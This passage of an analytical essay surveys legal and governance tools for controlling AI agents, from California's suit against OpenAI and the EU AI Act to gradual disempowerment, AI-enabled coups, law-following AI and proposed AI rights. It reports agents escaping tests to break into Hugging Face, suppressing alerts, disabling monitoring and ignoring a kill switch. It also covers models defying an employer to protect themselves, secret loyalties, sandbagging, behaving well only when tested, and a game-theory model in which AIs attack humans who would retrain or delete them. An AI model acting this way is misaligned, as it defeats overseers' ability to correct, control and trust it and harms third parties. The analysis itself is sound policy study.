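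The suit supports the view that general laws can deal with AI agents even when a law written for AI can't. But it also depends heavily on one official's willingness to bring it, and California has financial reasons to be lenient with the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but another attorney general might decide not to.

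In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose confidential information. This would fill part of the gap, but each developer would still write the framework by which the state judges it. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied, and Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating. Vague wording in a developer's framework makes this kind of dispute harder for the state to win.

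### Where the European rules fit agents badly

The AI Act's detailed requirements for human oversight are in a separate set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or the courts. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use, which is hard to specify for an agent that can do almost any office task. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider genuinely excluded high-risk uses, so a disclaimer in the terms of service might not be enough. But the EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

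High-risk systems must have a "stop" button, or something similar, that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this naive, because somebody has to recognise when to stop the agent and there may be no safe state to return to. If an agent has sent 300 emails and paid 12 of 40 invoices, stopping it leaves the work half done, and nobody can unsend the emails. These are good reasons not to rely on a stop button, but it is still worth having. Hugging Face would have been better off if OpenAI had halted its agents at any point in the attack, even without a safe state to return to.

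The Act also divides responsibility in a way that suits agents poorly. Providers must design oversight measures, but the Act doesn't clearly require the businesses that use their systems to implement them. Providers must report a serious incident once they can establish that their model or system caused it. Establishing the cause can be difficult if one company trained the model, another built the agent and a third supplied the tool the agent used to cause the damage. The toolmaker often has no direct duties under the Act.

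Regulators would also need staff who understand what developers tell them, because a 3% fine is not much of a threat if the regulator can't find the violation. In late 2025 the EU's AI Office had about 125 employees for all its work, including promoting AI. METR, which does little more than test what agents can do, had 30. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $241,000 to $422,000 at the leading AI companies' European offices.

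The American laws avoid some of these problems because the duties they impose depend on the size of the developer, not on what a system is for. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, this approach leaves out small companies that build very capable agents.

### Boards, trusts and the White House accord

Directors can respond faster than regulators and have better access to the company's inner workings. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls its business and has a safety committee that can stop the release of a model. Bonta helped secure this arrangement when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. He signed a binding agreement that required a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. But the power to stop a release did not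 help in July, when the agents broke out of a test.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. This addresses O'Reilly's complaint that the people who are supposed to restrain a company make money when they don't. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust has never publicly overruled Anthropic's management, so outsiders can't tell whether it restrains the company or hasn't tried to.

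OpenAI's board tried to exercise control in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the staff and the investor could destroy the company's value by leaving. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares. Insiders' ability to refuse is a safeguard only if they refuse the right things, and in this case they rejected a decision by the people responsible for oversight.

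Courts can also hold directors to a duty of oversight. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that would warn them of serious legal risks, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. OpenAI's staff also received warnings for weeks before the July attack, so a shareholder might ask whether the company had a reliable way to pass them to the board.

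Such a lawsuit would be hard to win because carelessness isn't enough, and any damages would go to the company, not to victims like Hugging Face. Delaware's judges are more willing to blame directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking bad business risks. SB 53 may help because it makes following the published framework a legal duty, so directors who ignore breaches of it are ignoring illegal conduct.

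The White House accord of September 29, 2026, relies on similar corporate tools. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it directly. A state can still sue a company for misleading customers if it falsely tells them that it keeps these promises, much as Bonta is suing OpenAI. But such lawsuits also give companies a reason to promise less.

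### Pausing without being told to

Developers have sometimes stopped work without a legal order. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that OpenAI strengthened its containment and slowed some of its training after the July attack. This included a two-week pause in training models for release. After another incident on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended its riskier training for several weeks in August. These decisions delayed the companies' work in a very competitive market, so they are evidence that a developer can restrain itself.

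But OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had escaped, and a company willing to stop an agent may be unable to. Bonta alleges that on September 20 OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot, yet the training run continued for another two hours before a person intervened. OpenAI had by then introduced what it called security hardening. In October, the Associated Press reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a "kill switch", so staff stopped it manually.

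A company can easily withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to stop developing a model if the model lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its reasoning isn't absurd, because a cautious developer that stops alone may lose the market to a careless one. But if every developer reasons this way, none will stop when the race is close, which is when they are most likely to cut corners. SB 53 does not prevent this kind of change. A developer that materially changes its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

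A joint pause would remove the competitive objection. On September 4 Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the three main state laws, asked the leading developers to negotiate a common pace of development and let third parties verify it. According to KTVU, they said they were doing so because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. Evidently they did not think their own laws were quick enough. But a pact could raise problems under competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products, which is why some AI companies want the exemption that Hawley opposes.

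### Outside evaluators and Anthropic's bill

Anthropic is lobbying for a federal law that could block the release of a model against the developer's wishes. Under its draft, as described by Tom's Hardware, citing Politico, evaluators registered with the US Department of Commerce would periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release.

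The bill would do more than SB 53, which gives nobody the power to stop a model. Critics can fairly object to its high threshold. The bill counts harm a model could do as well as harm it has done, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but a model that could carry out a dozen attacks like the one on Hugging Face might still fall below it. According to Tom's Hardware, no other department, agency or official could order a developer to stop a release. If that included state officials, the bill might weaken enforcement in states like California. The bill also concerns releases, so it might not have stopped the tests in which the 2026 break-ins happened.

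Developers could also pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. A similar conflict of interest arose before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave many bad securities their highest rating.

Experimental evidence suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor strongly affects what the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that these auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. The researchers had a random half of the factories use auditors assigned by lottery and paid from a common fund, and re-measured some of the results. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely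 that a plant had met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Congress could pay AI evaluators in the same way, with fees from developers going into a common fund. Independent payment would make evaluators more honest, but they could still be wrong, because checking an AI agent is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. An evaluator can't expect a clear answer from repeating a test on another day, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

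### Copies without a company, and losses too large to pay

All of these tools assume that a developer can change or withdraw its model. A developer can do this when customers use the model on its own servers, but it cannot change or withdraw the copies people have downloaded of an open-weight model, one whose underlying numbers are published so that anyone can run it. European authorities could order the developer to withdraw such a model from the market, but the order would not delete those copies. Someone could remove a copy's safety training at home and run an agent on it, and neither SB 53 nor a board committee's oversight would apply to that person.

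Hacking law and negligence would still apply to whoever ran the copy, if the police could find them, and a court could often order a cloud company to stop hosting it. But if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that downloadable models are only months behind the best models, controls on the leading developers won't hold back dangerous abilities for long. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

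The other limit is the company's ability to pay. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, but the law's threshold for catastrophic damage is $1 billion, so a company it covers might not earn enough in a year to pay for even the smallest catastrophe. The nuclear industry faced the same difficulty. American law requires the operator of each large reactor to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion.

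Nuclear operators have a reason to watch each other because each may have to pay for another's accident. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants. A similar pool for AI developers would give the companies that signed the White House accord a financial interest in whether the others were keeping it. But the nuclear scheme also caps the industry's liability and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the victims of a larger accident. The scheme works because even a very bad nuclear accident eventually ends and somebody can add up the damage, which may not be true of an AI agent that nobody can stop.

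## Governments and firms whose human staff are replaced

All the tools for controlling AI developers depend on governments to enforce them, and governments act through officials, judges, police officers and soldiers. Grace pointed out that companies are made of humans too. If AI agents take over much of this work, people may find it harder to control these governments and companies.

### Martial law in South Korea

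On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea. His opponents controlled the National Assembly, and the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly, 151 of its 300 members, demands it. To keep martial law in force, Yoon had to stop the members from meeting.

The Asia Business Daily's *"Arrest Them All"... The Tense 'Night of Martial Law' Reconstructed* gives the prosecutors' account, which alleges that more than 4,700 soldiers and police officers moved against the Assembly and the election commission. Police blocked the Assembly's gates, let lawmakers through for about half an hour, and then blocked them again. Yoon allegedly told one commander to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out, even if his soldiers had to shoot. Other officers formed teams to arrest 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker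 and the leaders of both main parties.

Some lawmakers climbed over walls to get into the Assembly, while citizens and staff obstructed the troops. According to *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026), one security officer held on to two soldiers as they pushed past his colleagues. At 1:03 a.m. the 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law. If the soldiers had removed 40 of them, the vote would have failed. Yoon agreed before dawn to lift martial law.

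The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. According to the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the judges found that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police. In other words, many of them carried out Yoon's orders slowly or half-heartedly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, for example, testified that he told reinforcements to wait at a bridge instead of coming to the Assembly.

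Nobody appears to have counted how many soldiers held back. Two special forces units sent 466 soldiers, according to The Asia Business Daily, and the prosecutors described only about 53 of them entering the main building. But crowds and barricades also kept soldiers out, so the other 400 or so were not all refusing orders.

South Korean statutes did little to encourage this reluctance. The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders* explains that Article 25 of the law on military service requires soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders. Courts have held that nobody has to obey a plainly illegal order, but a soldier at the Assembly would have had to judge the president's order within minutes and risk punishment for judging wrongly. In June 2026 the defence ministry was still considering giving soldiers a right to object to illegal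 orders and sometimes refuse them. Opposition lawmakers feared that soldiers would abuse this right.

A South Korean constitutional amendment that would have required parliament to approve martial law failed in May 2026, after the main opposition party boycotted one vote and blocked another, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. That December, Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, was still promising constitutional safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026).

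The criminal courts have done more. Yoon received a life sentence and appealed. In September 2026, a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to nine to 18 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Future commanders now have a strong personal reason to refuse a similar order.

Reluctant soldiers are still an unreliable safeguard. In 1980, under the dictator Chun Doo-hwan, South Korean troops killed hundreds of people, possibly many more, in Gwangju. A leader can also promote loyal officers. The German research institute GIGA (2025) calls Yoon's attempt a "self-coup", in which an elected leader seizes powers the law denies him, and attributes it partly to his politicisation of the security forces. Several of his commanders passed on his orders, but he could not handpick the thousands of people below them.

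### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats a government's dependence on its soldiers as one example of a much more general pattern. Its argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve most people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
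3. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already gains by harming people, AI may help it do so more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. A company that no longer needs workers, for example, can spend its profits on lobbying against laws that protect them.
6. If this continues, people could permanently lose the power to direct resources or events, and eventually the means to feed themselves.

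Companies make coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output is paid to workers. If AI did most of the work, much less of this money would reach workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace staff with AI even if their managers have doubts, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

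Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose people direct $20 trillion of spending in a $30 trillion economy, and the economy then grows to $300 trillion while their spending grows to $40 trillion. They would be twice as rich, but their share would have fallen from two-thirds to about 13%. Many people might not notice or mind this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy, so that food and housing became unaffordable.

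States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has encouraged governments to educate their citizens and give them rights, and cite South Korea's transition from dictatorship to democracy as an example. They compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which gets its money from oil or other natural resources and so depends less on its citizens. AI could also do the work of police officers and soldiers, who can now refuse orders or let a hated government fall.

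According to the argument about culture, a harmful ideology can survive for a long time, but if it ruins the communities that hold it, fewer people will be left to pass it on. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read. In a small example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, which ended up in the training data for later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

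One system might be able to correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. The payments would solve the economic problem only as long as the government wanted to keep making them.

People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI agent did exactly what its user asked. This would be an extreme form of what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control.

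### Leaders who don't need willing subordinates

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a danger that could develop faster. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has always needed many people to cooperate, or at least not to interfere. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this need in three ways.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, a colonel kept reinforcements waiting at a bridge. An AI force that obeyed only Yoon would not have waited, and it might have reached the National Assembly before most of the lawmakers did.

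AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers, and then sell the model to the army. If AI systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The loyalty might be hard to detect, and the deception experiment that Kolt cites suggests that standard safety training might not remove it.

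A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable models to themselves. They could run thousands of copies to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons, while their opponents had only human staff and older software.

In a coup of this kind a human keeps control, so it is not strictly a loss of control, however terrible the result. In gradual disempowerment there may be nobody in charge and nobody who wanted the outcome. This affects which existing tools can help. A court can imprison a coup leader whose attempt fails, and the threat of prison may deter others, but it has nobody to imprison if thousands of companies and ministries each lawfully replaced their staff.

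The two dangers could also occur together. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that someone attempting a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use other people to check on it. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself. A leader who had replaced every disobedient general with AI would have no generals left to help stop it.

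No government could do without soldiers today, and an army of machines would still need people to supply and repair it. But a leader wouldn't have to replace everyone. Yoon failed by 39 votes, and a few hundred obedient machines at the doors of the Assembly might have changed the outcome.

### Oil, pensions and shares

The evidence from rentier states is mixed. Kuwait and Qatar live largely on oil and gas, and their citizens have limited political power. But Norway also has a lot of oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil has made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies, at least since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect.

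Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established democracies can survive when the government needs less tax from its citizens. But Norway still needs its citizens to work as nurses, civil servants and soldiers. AI could reduce that need as well, so the comparison with oil may understate the danger.

An institution's need for people's work doesn't guarantee them any influence. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, yet they can't vote and have little say in how the country is run. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly don't work, but governments spend heavily on them because they vote in large numbers, so votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, pensioners have always lived among workers who expect to retire and who staff the police, the courts and the polling stations. No country has tested whether votes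 would still protect people if almost nobody's labour were needed.

Ownership might protect people too. Even if a company employs only AI agents, its profits ultimately belong to people or to bodies that people run, with rare exceptions such as Bayern's memberless companies. But Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital may not be enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and lost power to factory owners. Many of their families stayed rich, though, so the example is better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment. Ownership is also very unequal. The poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of the country's shares, so ownership would protect them very little without redistribution.

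The history of automation is another reason for doubt. Machines have taken over most farm work, weaving and arithmetic, yet labour's share of American output has stayed at about 60% for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually do those too. They also present a simplified economic model in which wages rise as automation spreads and collapse only shortly before it is complete. If that model is right, good wages today are weak evidence about what will happen later, and the theory is hard to test because both sides expect much the same figures for years.

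As far as outsiders can tell, governments have not yet replaced many officials with AI agents. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI program called Diella as a minister and promised it would keep corruption out of public contracts. The appointment was largely a publicity gesture, but the promise matches one of the motives Kulveit and colleagues expect to drive automation, that software doesn't take bribes.

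### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, the paper includes the feedback that worsens the problem but omits the feedback that would slow it. People respond to what they think is happening, much as customers who believe a bank is failing can bring it down by withdrawing their money. If enough people expect AI to take their jobs and influence, they may organise against it well before it does.

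People might notice that human staff were being replaced and coordinate to stop it. South Korea gives this some support, since crowds reached the National Assembly within hours of the 2024 martial law declaration. But gradual replacement is harder to recognise as a threat than soldiers breaking windows. If a ministry replaced 3% of its remaining human staff each year, about 60% of the original posts would be gone after 30 years. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that companies profiting from automation would use their money to influence politicians and public opinion.

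In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded because the studios still needed them. The same strike would achieve much less once the studios could manage without writers, so resistance probably has to come early, when the danger is least obvious.

Jedlička expects that anticipation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict, and that events could branch or reverse in ways nobody can predict from current trends. His criticism gives reason to doubt that a decline would be smooth, but no reason to expect a good outcome. It also rests mostly on historical analogies, as does much of the paper he criticises.

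### AI agents that refuse

If AI agents replace soldiers and officials, developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders, an idea known as law-following AI. This might work better than relying on people to refuse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, the troops went in, and Xu went to prison. If all of a leader's agents ran on one model that reliably refused such orders, he could not get around a refusal by asking another agent. But he could replace them all at once by retraining the model or buying another. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want auditors to check models for secret loyalties, and several independent groups to share access to the most capable systems.

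Deciding which orders are unlawful would be difficult. Yoon claimed to be using the president's constitutional power, and the Constitutional Court took 111 days to rule against him. An AI agent could read the relevant law in seconds, but it would depend on others for the facts, and a dishonest commander could tell it that armed rebels had occupied the Assembly. The South Korean opposition's fear that soldiers would abuse a right to refuse also applies more strongly to AI agents. An agent that can overrule its commander could do so mistakenly, and all its copies would be likely to make the same mistake.

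Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether AI agents would refuse wrongful orders is discouraging. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people could earn more by having a helper misreport the result of a die roll. Language models were much more likely than human helpers to obey when told outright to cheat. Explicitly forbidding the models to cheat reduced this, but a leader planning a coup is unlikely to give that instruction. However, a small lie about a die roll is very different from an attack on a parliament, and developers train models much more heavily to refuse violent requests.

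The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a closer comparison, because hundreds took part although they recognised that the work was wrong. The models at Summit Bridge defied their employer, but they did so to protect themselves or their goals, and that kind of disobedience would not help a parliament. None of these cases tested whether an AI agent would refuse a plausible but illegal order from a head of state. Soldiers have sometimes acted as a check on illegal orders, and without such tests, a government that replaced them with AI agents would not know whether the agents would do the same.

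### Whether aligned AI would be enough

Agents that refused every unlawful order would make coups much harder, but they might do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because replacing a workforce is usually legal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough, since the systems would serve companies and governments whose own incentives were drifting away from what people need.

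Critics reply that this defines alignment too narrowly, because AI systems that really served people's interests could warn them that they were losing influence and help them agree on a response. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, since they suggest developing AI delegates to represent individuals in negotiations and politics.

An AI system that is perfectly loyal to one company can still contribute to an outcome that is worse for everyone. Suppose a retailer asks such a system whether to replace its 5,000 employees. The system might truthfully say that everyone would be worse off if every company did this, but that the retailer will go bankrupt if it is the only one that doesn't. The retailer would replace its staff, and so would its competitors after receiving the same advice. To prevent this, the companies would need a binding agreement or a law. AI advisers could help draft one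 and check who was complying, but they couldn't make the companies or the government want it.

An AI system that served humanity as a whole, and had the power to hold companies and governments to such an agreement, could solve the problem. But people would then depend on the system continuing to serve them, and couldn't take the power back if its developers had made a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues, who don't claim to have a better answer, propose measuring how many important decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI profits to subsidise human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries will try harder to get round a limit the more money it costs them.

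## Proposals to bring AI agents themselves under the law

If limits on replacing people are only stopgaps, AI agents will often act while nobody is watching. Several legal scholars want the laws for that situation to cover the agents as well as the companies behind them. Under their proposals, an agent might have legal duties, or hold property that it could lose. It might have to act through a company, or carry a registration number that can be traced to a person.

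### Duties for agents that are not legal persons

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, covering about as many areas of law as a person's duties do. Companies also have legal duties, but the law enforces them through the people who act for the company. In 2014 a New York court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person, partly because a chimpanzee can't bear legal duties. Under the proposal, AI agents could have duties without becoming legal persons, because they would not need rights in return.

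A legal duty achieves little if nobody can punish the agent for breaking it, so O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on how agents are designed. They propose that the law require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least for high-stakes work such as government. Such an agent would still be loyal to its user, but only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

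Earlier writers on this idea imagined engineers translating each statute into computer code, which might work for a speed limit but not for a rule that requires "reasonable" care. Current language models can read a statute in ordinary English and look up recent cases. An agent collecting a debt, for example, could find the law on threatening letters, compare its draft with it, and consult a lawyer if the answer was unclear. Not every law would need the same weight, and O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise the core of constitutional and criminal law. Customers can use an agent that refuses to break into a bank's computers, but they would soon abandon one that stops work because a form is a day late.

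Giving AI agents legal duties could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where no human seems to have intended the break-in. If the agents had a duty to stay out of other people's computers, a court could ask whether they had breached that duty, and then whether OpenAI had built them to obey it. The court would still have to decide how to apply a word like "intentionally" to software, perhaps using the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose.

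The proposal is most useful where liability is weak. American law often protects officials and the state from lawsuits over illegal acts, so the threat of damages may not deter a government from misusing its AI agents. A law-following agent at a tax office would refuse to search through opposition politicians' files, as a human clerk can. This would restore one condition of control, having insiders who can refuse, and would work before any harm was done.

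Developers would have to be able to build a law-following agent, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't follow the law by default. AI companies already instruct their agents to obey the law, but in the experiments on market-sharing and blackmail, written instructions alone had a limited effect. A developer that could reliably train an agent to obey the law in unfamiliar situations could probably also train it to respect its user's wishes, and would then have solved much of the alignment problem. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is a more legitimate target for this training than a developer's own values. That seems right, since voters can change a law but not a company's training methods. But this legitimacy doesn't make the training easier, and a misaligned agent might obey the law only during tests.

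### Rights as a way to avoid conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what the law could do about AI systems whose training has failed. They consider systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and have moderate power, meaning that people can't reliably control them but they can't reliably defeat people. Salib and Goldstein don't think today's systems are that powerful, and OpenAI was able to switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

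Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system shares only 40% of the developer's goals, the developer would prefer one that shares 80%, and can legally delete or retrain the old system at any time. Either would stop the system from pursuing its current goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would side with the developer.

Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game between humans and AIs in which each side can "attack", meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or "ignore", meaning leave the other alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each cell below lists the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

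| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AIs therefore do better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

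Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because they already expect humans to destroy them. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem because it relies on training rather than deterrence.

A right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs are large enough. Suppose humans exploit the AIs without destroying them, and the two sides share the 5,000 that humans would have gained from an attack. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to attacking, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs to ignoring them. A split of 1,500 and 3,500 satisfies both, but no split would if the total were 4,000 or less. Humans would also give up something by respecting the right, so the AIs would have reason to expect them to withdraw it later.

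Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, as companies already do. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power, which it could use for its own goals. Without an enforceable contract, each side would be tempted to take what the other supplied and give nothing back. In the paper's example, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side, but a side that cheats an honest partner gets 5. If a court can make the cheater pay damages, cheating is worth only 2, so both sides keep the bargain. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

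A surprise attack earns 5,000, much more than one exchange, but it ends the game and any further trade. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, so if both expect to trade for longer than that, each does better by not attacking.

This calculation treats a payoff in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later payoffs would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, even endless trade is worth less than the 5,000 from attacking. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. If the AIs think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance at each exchange that humans will end the trade and destroy them, *d* is 0.999 and endless trade is worth only 3,000, so they would do better to attack. Larger exchanges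 would make peace more secure, since trade would be worth 30,000 at the same risk if each exchange were worth 30.

Trade also doesn't remove the danger that both sides attack because each expects the other to. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, it is the better choice as long as the chance of the other side attacking is below five in six. If trade is worth 5,500, that chance has to be below one in three. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights would also reduce this danger, because it would show the AIs that humans intended to trade.

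There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

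For trade to last, people would need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 of legal work by doing so, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers if its own computing time was worth more in other uses. This works only if people don't need whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips could pay people in food and electricity, but an AI short of electricity would compete with people for it and would gain by letting them starve.

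Rights could also make an AI rich, and eventually strong enough that it no longer needed peace. Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so each would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95% and a war would destroy only 2%, it could expect about 93% from fighting. The AI would then have reason to keep the peace only if it expected at least that much from doing so, including its gains from future trade.

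Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst, granting it rights would delay the conflict. They accept that the delay could make humans' eventual defeat more certain, but think this is less likely than it seems. Their reply depends on conflict being almost inevitable otherwise. If people could contain the AI another way, letting it get rich would add a danger. To reduce that danger, they would deny AIs broad privacy rights and the right to copy or improve themselves. An AI would keep its other rights only if it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous.

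The proposal would restore a sanction that works, because an agent that owns property can lose it. The agent has to plan far ahead, though it doesn't have to be well-meaning. A promise of future income might have meant little to the agents in the Hugging Face attack that agreed to ruin their own scores. Salib and Goldstein also concede more about the failure of current law than O'Keefe and colleagues do, because they think current law makes a catastrophic conflict more likely. But their remedy is contract, property and tort law, which are among the oldest legal tools. The hardest part might be persuading a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a system to let the system keep its earnings.

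### Companies that hold the agents

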